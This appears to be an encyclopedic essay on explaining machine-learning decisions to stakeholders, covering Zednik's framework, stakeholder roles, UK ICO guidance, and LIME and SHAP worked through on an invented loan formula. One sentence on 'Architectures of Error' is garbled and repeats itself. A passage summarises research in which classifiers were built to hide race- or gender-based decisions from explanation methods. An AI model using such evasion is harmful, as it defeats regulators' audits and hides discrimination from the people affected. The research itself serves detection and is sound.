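# Explaining Model Decisions to Stakeholders: The Limits of Explanations from Behaviour and Training Data

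## What it means to explain a model's decision

An explanation of a model's decision is an account of why a machine-learning system produced a particular output for a particular case, such as why a bank's software rated an applicant a bad risk or why a diagnostic tool flagged a scan. Banks, hospitals and public bodies use such systems to make or inform decisions about individuals, and those individuals often want reasons, as do the regulators who inspect the systems. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) have developed many techniques for producing such explanations. Most describe how the output depends on the input, while a smaller group traces it back to the data the system learned from. Whether either kind of explanation gives people the reasons they wanted is disputed.

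### How a model gets its rule

A model, in this sense, is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in facts about a case and returns an output such as a risk score. The parameters determine how much each fact counts and how the facts are combined. In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that finds the rule from examples, rather than writing the rule directly as in conventional software. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that developers choose the general form of the model, the learning algorithm and the data, but not normally the final values of the parameters. To that extent they do not decide how the model solves its problem.

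The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes credit scoring, a simple example of the procedure. The model builder collects records of past borrowers, including enough defaulters to learn from (at least 1,500, by a traditional rule of thumb), and turns each record into a set of characteristics, such as the share of available credit in use. Logistic regression, a statistical method, then finds the weights that best predict, from the characteristics at the start of a period, which borrowers defaulted during it. A typical model had eight to fifteen characteristics. The builder converts the weights into points, adds the points into a score, and checks the result against borrowers whose records weren't used in the fitting. The number of points deducted for a late payment is therefore calculated from the records, but each lender chooses its own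 cut-off score according to its business strategy and the risk it considers acceptable.

A rule of that size fits on one page, but many current models are far larger. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that the most common type was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of reported uses. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that examiners found car lenders whose scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand variables.

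The makers of such a model can usually open the file and read every parameter, but Zednik gives two reasons why this may not help them. Parameters interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of many others, and neural networks often form intermediate categories that correspond to no single parameter. Zednik imagines a loan system that combines several data points into something like "foolhardy" and marks down the victim of a Ponzi scheme, in whom a bank employee would have noticed nothing unusual. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, concludes that parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation. Developers can't always rely on the training data instead. Sarkar estimates that fifty people checking the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research dataset, would need nearly 300 eight-hour days at thirty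 seconds a picture.

The firm that makes the decision may know even less, because it often buys the model from someone else. In a 2026 survey of about 100 British financial firms, only 24% said they had a deep understanding of the third-party AI systems they relied on, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026).

### A loan model small enough to read

Large models raise so many difficulties at once that it helps to begin with one that raises almost none. Suppose that a lender scores applicants with this invented formula:

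score = 40 + 5 × income − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

Income is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant earns $40,000 a year, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 40 + 20 − 20 + 4 = 44, so the lender refuses her. Suppose that the weights came from the records of the lender's past borrowers, much as the Federal Reserve describes, and that a manager picked the cut-off.

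The formula is cruder than any lender would use, but anyone can check the decision with simple arithmetic. The factors are also easy to compare. One missed payment subtracts as many points as $20,000 of yearly income, or five years at the same address, adds. If the applicant reads all this and still feels that nobody has told her why, the reason is not that the model is too complex.

### What the model does and what it tracks

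Zednik's paper sorts the things people might want to know about a system. It uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, by which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that matters for explaining it. Opacity therefore varies with the person, and an engineer, a regulator and an applicant may each lack different knowledge. To describe these gaps, Zednik borrows from David Marr, a vision scientist who argued in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system covers three levels. The computational level concerns what the system does and why, the algorithmic level how it does it step by step, and the implementational level where in the hardware the steps take place. Questions about how and where matter mostly to the people who build and repair systems. Most others need the computational level, where Zednik separates the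 question of what a system does from the question of why it does it, since the two are easily confused.

The answer to a "what" question is the function *f* that maps the system's input states to its output states. For the loan model, *f* is the formula. Someone who knows its output for every combination of inputs, such as 44 for the numbers 4, 2 and 2, can answer the question completely without knowing that the numbers concern money or people.

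A "why" question is about the world that the numbers represent. In Marr's terms, it concerns the "appropriateness" of the system's behaviour in its environment. For Zednik, answering it means identifying a regularity *f′* among real things, either where the model learned or where it now operates, and showing that *f* tracks it. Suppose the lender's records show that people who had missed payments defaulted more often than others, while people with higher incomes or settled addresses defaulted less often. The score tracks this regularity by falling with missed payments and rising with higher income or a settled address. An investigator has to look at borrowers to find this out, so Zednik remarks that making a system transparent may involve "looking out" rather than "looking inside".

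"Appropriateness" can suggest more than a match between *f* and *f′*. If *f* tracks *f′*, the model fits its surroundings in one respect, but the framework has no separate place for the question of whether a lender should act on *f′*. Zednik does expect examiners to establish whether a loan system associates a foreign place of birth with high risk. They would learn that it does from the answer to the "why" question, but their grounds for objecting would come from anti-discrimination law.

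The scheme has critics on other grounds. *Architectures of Error* (2025) complains in *Architectures of Error* (2025)

According to a philosophical study of how people and AI systems write code, frameworks like Zednik's give little concrete guidance for systems with randomness built in. A language model can return different answers to the same input, so its *f* has to assign probabilities to outputs instead of giving a single output. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that neural networks blur the line between Marr's lower two levels. Neither difficulty affects the loan model, which always returns the same score for the same input.

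### The tank classifier

Zednik illustrates the value of asking both questions with a well-known story. A neural network learned to label photographs of tanks correctly as friendly or enemy. But the photographs showed all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting them by weather.

The labels alone make the network look excellent. But a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that counted most towards the output, would describe *f* more closely and would probably pick out the clouds. The regularity *f′* is a coincidence between allegiance and weather in one collection of photographs. The coincidence alone would not show that the network relies on the clouds, because it might have learned the shapes of turrets from the same pictures. Someone who knows both *f* and *f′* can predict, before any new test, that the network will label a friendly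 tank under cloud as an enemy.

The story also suggests that developers can set a model's training objective without knowing what problem the model is solving, contrary to a natural assumption that *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The objective here was to tell friend from enemy, but the network found a way of meeting that objective on those particular photographs.

Zednik calls the tank story "probably apocryphal", and Gwern Branwen, who collected versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, agrees. Depending on the version, the network detects the time of day or how the film was developed. Branwen traces the likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The story is therefore not evidence of how often models go wrong in this way. Branwen also quotes a real experiment from 2016, in which Ribeiro and colleagues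 deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. After seeing explanations of its outputs, almost all participants identified the problem, and their trust in the classifier dropped substantially.

In both cases the explanation seems to show whether the decision was justified only because everyone already agrees that cloud is no reason to fire on a tank. There is no such agreement about the loan applicant. Missed payments are associated with default, but she may still think the refusal was wrong.

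### Three questions in one

When a loan applicant asks the lender "why did you refuse me?", she may be asking what the model responded to. The answer could be that her missed payments took away 20 points, her income added 20 and her address added 4, which left her 16 short of the cut-off. This is a functional explanation, which shows how the output depends on the input. It describes the model's functional behaviour, meaning its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of what happens inside the model.

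She may instead be asking where that response came from, such as why a missed payment takes off ten points and not three. A training-data explanation points to the examples, or the patterns in them, from which the model learned. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water, without mentioning the valley. Training-data explanations need care even for a small model, because characteristics overlap. The Federal Reserve notes that a characteristic's weight in a joint model is likely to differ from the weight it would get alone. The ten points therefore measure what missed payments add to the prediction once income and address are in the formula. The data also cannot account for the cut-off, since the same records and the same score would have got her the loan if the manager had picked 40.

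Or she may be asking whether two missed payments are a good reason to refuse her. She can accept the arithmetic and the history and still object that she missed the payments while in hospital, or that points for staying put penalise people who move for work. Figures in the Federal Reserve's report give her some support. Of new accounts that went to people scoring below 520 on the FICO scale, the most widely used in the United States, about 40% later turned seriously bad, so most did not. The lender can reply that the rate was under 1% for people scoring 760 or more, and that it cannot afford to investigate every small loan. Deciding between these arguments requires a view about what lenders owe applicants, which neither the formula nor the records provide.

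In this last case she wants the rationale, meaning the considerations on which the decision rests and why they are good reasons for it. A justification is an argument that a decision, or the rule behind it, is right by some stated standard, such as accuracy, fairness or the law. Writers apply the word at different scales. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter, applies it to single decisions. It treats a justification as a narrative, like a judge's written reasons, that shows how a decision fits a set of rules, and it accepts that different justifications can support opposite decisions on the same facts. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves the term for the use of a model as a whole, and separates epistemic justification (whether the outputs are reliable) from moral justification (whether, among other things, the use is fair and legitimate). Justifying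 a model's general use does not necessarily justify each decision. A lender might have a good case for its scoring rule but a poor one for applying it to someone just out of hospital.

### Explanations that come afterwards

The loan model's formula provides its functional explanation. A model with a thousand inputs usually needs a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Because this explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about how the model works. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. If the lender told the applicant that her age had counted against her, the explanation would be unfaithful, because age is not in the formula.

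The error is harder to spot with larger models. In *Explainability*'s example, an analyst studies COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. The simpler model may use a defendant's sex even if COMPAS does not. The problem also arises in practice. The CFPB's examiners found that car lenders had not checked whether their methods for selecting the reasons in refusal notices produced accurate results.

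A decision can have more than one faithful explanation. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) observes that people can almost always explain the same decision in several ways. For example, "you missed two payments" and "your income was too low to make up for the payments you missed" are both true of the loan applicant. The same paper suggests that the complete model and its training data might be a complete explanation, but one that no person could take in. The loan model is an exception, because its formula fits on one line and a patient applicant could work through the borrowers' records. She would then know what the model responded to and where that response came from, but she could still dispute whether it was a good reason for the decision.

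Investigators can easily get the first two matters, behaviour and data, wrong, but they broadly agree on what a correct answer would look like. They disagree about the third, and about whether explaining a decision includes answering it. Zednik concludes that XAI appears well equipped for the questions people are most likely to ask, and takes the applicant's question to be about which factors led to the outcome. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, also uses credit scoring as the test case but argues nearly the opposite, that a technical explanation gives the consumer little she can use and that a right to explanation should include a legal justification. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes a factual explanation of what influenced the outcome from a normative explanation of why the standard is just, and argues that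 providing one does not automatically provide the other.

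## Who asks for explanations, and what they need them for

The refused applicant might want an explanation of the loan model, and the lender's developers, branch staff, managers and regulator also have questions about its formula. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that a system is interpretable only to someone in particular. They distinguish six roles people can have around a machine-learning system, and one of their examples is a loan application.

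### Six roles around one loan

| Role | In the loan example | Typical question | What the answer must let them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | The developers who fitted the formula and the firm that owns it | Where does the score go wrong? | Repair or improve the model |
| Operators | The employee who enters the applicant's details | Did I enter the right facts? | Operate the model correctly |
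| Executors | The senior staff who decide what follows from a score | How far can we trust a 44? | Rely on the score or overrule it |
| Decision subjects | The applicant | Why did you refuse me? | Contest the decision, or plan for the next application |
| Data subjects | Past borrowers whose records the developers used | How does my record affect other people? | Decide whether to ask for its deletion |
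| Examiners | The financial regulator or ombudsman | Did the lender act properly? | Audit the model and its decisions |

One person can have several roles, and it isn't always obvious who has which role. Tomsett and colleagues count the lender's senior staff as the executors, because the employee at the counter only passes on their decision. For a diagnostic tool, they debated whether the executor is the doctor, who recommends a treatment, or the patient, who accepts it.

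Suppose the lender gives everyone the same explanation, a list of the points that each fact added or took away. The employee can use it to catch mistakes. If she types the applicant's income as 40, forgetting to enter it in tens of thousands, the score jumps from 44 to 224, and the list shows income adding 200 points. The list is less useful to a developer. If a database fault resets people's years at their address to zero whenever they renew a lease, each list looks normal, and the fault shows up only when someone compares many applicants with their files. The managers mainly want to know how often people who score 44 fail to repay, which they can't learn from any breakdown of the score.

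To plan, the applicant needs to know that she fell 16 points short and that either $32,000 more in yearly income or eight more years at her address would make up the difference. To contest the refusal, she needs to see what the lender has on file. If one of the two missed payments is a clerical error, correcting it raises her score to 54 and she still fails, but if both are errors, she passes with 64. If both entries are right, she can still argue that payments she missed while in hospital should not count, and for that she needs the lender's reasons for counting them.

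Past borrowers may find that deleting their records achieves little, because the loan formula stays the same until someone refits it. Tomsett and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. A model that scores each applicant by looking up the most similar past cases would change as soon as the records were deleted. To test whether one fewer missed payment would have changed a decision, an examiner needs the version of the model that made it, so a lender that refits its formula every month has to keep the old versions.

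These interests can also conflict. If the lender tells applicants that each year at an address earns two points, some may overstate their stay, which raises their scores without making them safer borrowers. Tomsett and colleagues mention this worry about gaming and the owner's wish to protect its intellectual property. In practice, the owner decides how much each of the others sees.

### Needs that cut across roles

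A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need from an explanation. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that the role of "executor" covers both doctors and patients, who know very different things. An auditor may want to inspect a model as closely as its developer does but lack the developer's training. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they need.

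Their framework divides knowledge into formal (theory learned by study), instrumental (skill with tools) and personal (experience and values). Knowledge of each kind can be about machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting, which they call the milieu. The loan applicant may know no statistics but still know better than the lender why she missed two payments. They consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it covers the model and the data but leaves out the milieu. Their example is redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, which helped produce the disparities in lenders' records.

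One framework arranges stakeholders' needs in three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven more immediate objectives, such as debugging a model or contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, each of which can serve several objectives. For example, establishing that an applicant's score was unreliable gives her evidence for an appeal and gives a manager reason to rely on the score less.

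To try out this vocabulary, Suresh and colleagues used it to code 58 papers. Debugging a model appeared in 21, as did justifying or explaining an action. Complying with rules appeared in 17, deciding how to act on an output in 13, and learning about a field in 10. Contesting a decision appeared in only seven, and finding out how one's data is used in six. Papers in the last two groups mostly argued for the need on legal grounds and did not build anything to meet it. The sample wasn't random, and it left out papers that present a technique without discussing its users, so contesting a decision is probably an even rarer topic in the literature as a whole.

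Suresh and colleagues' scheme puts justifying an action and explaining it under one heading, although a bank employee may be able to explain a refusal without being able to justify it. Some papers also named persuading the user as an aim. Suresh and colleagues left this out because it serves the company that deploys the system, not a need of the user. But a customer who hears the bank's reasons may find it hard to tell whether the bank is justifying its decision or only trying to persuade her.

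### Six explanations of one decision

Two British bodies have turned this variety of needs into advice for organisations. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is joint guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator, and the national institute for data science. One part of it, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, describes six types of explanation:

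- rationale: the reasons that led to the decision, in plain language
- responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- data: what data the organisation used in this decision, and to train and test the model
- fairness: what it did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure
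- impact: how it considered and monitors the effects on the person and on society

The guidance also distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly, from outcome-based ones, which explain a particular result. For the loan applicant, an outcome-based data explanation would list her income, missed payments and years at her address, and say where the lender got them. A process-based one would describe the past borrowers' records and how the lender checked their quality. Responsibility explanations are strictly process-based, although the ICO also wants people to learn how a review would work.

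The ICO says the primary aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person it affects. Yet much of what it lists under "rationale" is functional explanation: which features mattered most and what part they played, in everyday language. It also asks organisations to show how the reasoning takes account of the individual's circumstances. The lender could not truthfully do this for someone who missed payments while in hospital, because its formula has no input for that fact. The ICO covers whether a pattern is a good reason for a decision under fairness, where it tells designers to check that the correlations a model has learned are justifiable. An applicant who received only the rationale explanation might therefore never hear the lender's case for counting missed payments.

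The guidance is not binding, although data protection law imposes duties of its own. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. It issued separate draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026 (Stevens & Bolton, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, 2026). That draft warns organisations against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", according to Inside Privacy. Regulations taking effect on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon, 2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In mid-November the Commission's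 report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### What researchers supply

Explanations are mostly written about by people who do not have to act on them. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, a follow-up by the team behind the six roles, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) divide those interested in the subject into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They observe that the first three groups write most of the literature and that users generally write none of it. They also note that the problem is old. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s followed explicit rules and could record every step, but end users could make little sense of these records because the steps did not resemble how human experts reason.

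In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what research on explaining models now produces. They searched the abstracts of papers from ICML and two similar conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for words such as "explainable", and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the papers mainly about explaining models. Gemini then answered twenty yes-or-no questions about each of the resulting 617 papers. By its count, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with human users. About 2% were mainly about data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output (the average in the paper's appendix is closer to 3%), compared with 18% for feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output.

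These figures describe what the papers claim, because the researchers did not ask the language model to judge whether a method works. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, but a sample of 25 is too small to show how reliable it was on any one question. They also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where they acknowledge that user studies are more common. When they repeated the analysis on 2025 papers from one computer vision and one language-processing conference, about a fifth included a user study. The shortage is therefore worst in the core machine-learning conferences, where most papers introduce new methods.

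The same team surveyed people who had used such methods. Excluding nine respondents who had worked only with models readable by design left 34 of the 43. Respondents could give several answers to most questions. Twenty-one had intended their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, and only ten for non-experts. Fifteen (44.1%) had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and the same number had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four had run a user study. Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

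Twenty-four of the 34 worked in academia and six in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. The questionnaire also combined understanding the results and explaining them in one option, so some of the fifteen may not have understood the results themselves. Three of the nine people the researchers set aside reported the same difficulty. Three is a very small number, but their answers suggest that a readable model's results are not always easy to explain.

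Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put clear definitions, stated purposes and tests with the intended users ahead of new methods, though they do not ask anyone to stop developing methods. A possible objection is that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them before laying any foundations. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods, not only theorems about existing ones. They answer the objection that quick, unrigorous methods already help practitioners by predicting that sound principles will achieve more in the long run, but their own survey gives the objectors some support. They have a better answer to the argument that deep learning also advanced by trial and error before theory caught up. Deep learning researchers could track their progress through rising accuracy on shared tests, and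 explanation research has no comparable measure.

### What users find missing

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked users about their unmet needs in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a study of generative AI, such as chatbots, rather than of decisions about individuals. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 end users, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 policymakers and policy advisers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether the AI tool they used offered each one.

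The groups gave the features similar average importance ratings, between 82 and 84 out of 100, but differed on whether the features were available. On average, 47% of end users who gave a definite answer said a feature was available, compared with 65% of builders and 60% of policymakers. The gap between importance and availability was about 35 points for end users, nearly twice the builders' gap. It was widest for indicators of how confident the system is in an answer, at 55 points for end users and about 30 for each of the other groups. Only 28% of end users thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

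The size of a gap means little by itself, because the calculation subtracts a percentage of yes-or-no answers from a rating on a five-point scale. Comparing groups is more informative, but it reflects only what people had noticed, which may differ from what the tools offered. Only 29% of end users had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its risks, compared with 73% of builders. Smith and colleagues see the pattern as a sign that builders have more power over which features exist, but they also say that builders may be better at finding information that is open to everyone.

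The features people wanted also depended on the task. When Smith and colleagues described an everyday request for information, 12% of end users put a statement of the tool's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% when the request concerned health. Only 8% chose a means of recourse in the health case. But these respondents were deciding whether to believe a chatbot, which makes them operators and executors in the terms of Tomsett and colleagues. Nobody had refused them anything, so the low figure doesn't show that people care little about appeals.

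## Explaining a decision by its inputs

Many methods explain a single decision without examining the model's internals. They run altered versions of the case through the model, record how the output changes and build a functional explanation from the results. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, while a counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The loan formula is a useful test case for these methods because anyone can read it directly and compare the explanations with it.

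### A simple model fitted around one case

One of the two best-known attribution methods is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near any one case. LIME makes up thousands of variants of the case by altering its inputs at random, and runs each variant through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the model's answers, giving more weight to the variants that most resemble the original. The weights in the simple formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

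Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model, *z* runs over the variants and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the number of inputs that *g* may use. The closeness weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original case, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

If LIME varied the applicant's three numbers and could use all of them, it would return the loan formula's own weights of 5, −10 and 2, because the formula uses the same weights for every applicant. If the lender stopped counting years at an address after the tenth, LIME would give two points a year for the applicant, who has been at hers for two years, and zero for someone who has stayed for twenty. A neighbourhood wide enough to cover both sides of the limit would give a figure between zero and two, which would be wrong for both people. The weights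 also depend on which output LIME explains. If it explained the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, a narrow neighbourhood around an applicant with 44 points might contain only refusals, and all three weights would be zero.

LIME can be good at exposing a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

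Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. LIME explains a picture by showing and hiding patches of it, so it cannot express why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", which depends on the colour of the whole picture. And if the model's output is far from linear even close to the case, there may be no straight-line formula that fits it. LIME can measure and report how well its formula matches the model's outputs on the variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that the fitting itself introduces.

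### Dividing up the difference

LIME's weights show how steeply the score changes near the applicant, but they do not add up to the 44 points she received. Another family of methods takes the whole difference between her score and that of a reference case and divides it among the inputs. The usual rule for dividing it comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on sharing a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the rule into a method called SHAP.

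The calculation begins with the reference applicant's inputs and replaces them one at a time with the real applicant's, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs have already changed, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. An input's average step is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

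The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other inputs, and *n* is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. If there are many reference cases, called the background data, v(S) is the average score across them. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*.

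Suppose the lender's average applicant earns $40,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for five years, which gives a score of 60. The refused applicant scored 44, so the explanation must divide 16 points among her inputs. Her income is average, so replacing it with the average changes nothing. Her extra missed payment lowers her score by 10 points, and her three fewer years at the address lower it by 6. The order in which the inputs are replaced makes no difference, because the formula only adds up separate terms. For any such formula, as Lundberg and Lee note, an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

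The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also takes 12 points off anyone who has missed at least two payments and has lived at their address for less than three years. The applicant now scores 32, which is 28 below the average applicant. If the missed payments change first, they lower the score by 10 points and the address then lowers it by 18. If the address changes first, it lowers the score by 6 and the missed payments then lower it by 22. The averages are −16 for missed payments and −12 for the address. They split the 12-point penalty equally between the two inputs, although neither input would have triggered it alone.

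Lundberg and Lee defend this division with a uniqueness theorem. Given a rule for treating missing inputs, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares and the base value must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get a share of zero. If a change to the model increases an input's contribution or leaves it the same, whichever other inputs are present, that input's share must not fall. The even split of the 12 points follows from these conditions, not from a decision by the lender.

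Three inputs have eight subsets, and each additional input doubles the number, so a car lender's model with a thousand variables has too many to go through. Software therefore estimates the Shapley values from a sample of subsets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, does this by fitting a linear formula much as LIME does, but with closeness weights that lead to the Shapley values.

### One applicant against three backgrounds

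The uniqueness theorem does not determine which background data to use. The table divides the refused applicant's 44 points among the inputs using three reference cases. The last is the average approved applicant, who has an income of $50,000, no missed payments and six years at the same address.

| Reference case | Its score | Income | Missed payments | Address | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
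| All three inputs at zero | 40 | +20 | −20 | +4 | +4 |
| Average applicant | 60 | 0 | −10 | −6 | −16 |
| Average approved applicant | 77 | −5 | −20 | −8 | −33 |

Even reading the formula term by term, which gives the top row, uses a background: an imaginary person with no income who has just moved in. Income counts for the applicant in that row, makes no difference when she is compared with the average applicant, and counts against her when she is compared with approved applicants. The model and the applicant are the same throughout, and each row is correct for its own background, but someone who receives only the numbers cannot tell which background was used. The comparison with approved applicants divides a 33-point gap among the inputs, although she needed only 16 more points to pass, so it is less useful to a refused applicant than it sounds.

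A lender that doesn't want to discuss an applicant's income can compare her with the average applicant without saying anything false. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues more generally that this kind of freedom lets a provider choose explanations that are hard to contest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the mathematics of these methods and treats the background as one of several choices. It responds to this freedom with a checklist of what to report.

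Another of those choices is how to treat missing inputs. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over people who share the applicant's known values. Suppose that the lender's file also records age, which the formula ignores, and that younger people have usually moved more recently. Learning that the applicant is 25 then lowers her expected score, so age gets a negative share, and she would be wrongly told that her age counted against her.

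The widely used alternative fills in the missing values from the background data without regard to the known ones, and gives age an attribution of zero. But it queries the model about people who may not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at one address for thirty years. The model's outputs for these people can then affect the explanation given to a real person.

### Methods that disagree, and models built to mislead them

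Organisations that use several explanation methods soon find that the results differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when they picked out different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought that the numbers from different methods could not be compared directly.

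Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods. They used data on defendants scored by COMPAS, the reoffending tool, and a standard set of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty characteristics each. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for those defendants. Pairs agreed more on which inputs were in the top five, but the data had only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, the kind of model that traditional credit scoring uses.

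Part of this disagreement is harmless. LIME's weights rank missed payments first among the loan formula's inputs, then income, then address. Shapley values computed against the average applicant put address second and income last. Both rankings are correct, because LIME measures how much the score would change if an input rose by one unit, while Shapley values measure how far each of the applicant's actual values moved her score from the average.

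The same explanation fits one of Krishna and colleagues' most consistent findings, that two closely related methods strongly disagree. One reports the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input, and the other multiplies that slope by the input's value. For the loan applicant, the first would give 5, −10 and 2, and the second 20, −20 and 4. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) takes this view of the whole field, observing that explanation methods draw on different evidence and answer different questions.

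But some disagreements between explanations are simply errors. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit applicant for whom approximate SHAP, run twice with the same model, data and question but different random numbers, produces two different sets of important inputs. People struggle to tell such errors from disagreements that arise because the explanations answer different questions. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners relied on a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

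*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Because this changes the model, greater agreement may mean that the model has become easier to describe, or only that the methods now give the same wrong answer.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided real cases purely on race or, with the German loan data, purely on gender, and hid this from the two methods. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test case. A regulator therefore cannot clear a lender of discrimination on these explanations alone, since a lender that discriminates could have built its model to fool them. The experiment did not measure how often honest developers' explanations mislead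 people.

### What an attribution reveals about a complex model

People usually want to draw further conclusions from an attribution. An applicant who reads that income counted against her will probably infer that earning a little more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in *PNAS*) examines when such inferences are safe. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the background data. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference case to the real one.

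The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in any specified way near the case and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this second condition, but the loan formula does not. Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing about how the model behaves near the case. More exactly, the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour that is present and the worst-case probability of correctly ruling out one that is absent add up to at most one, the same total a coin toss achieves.

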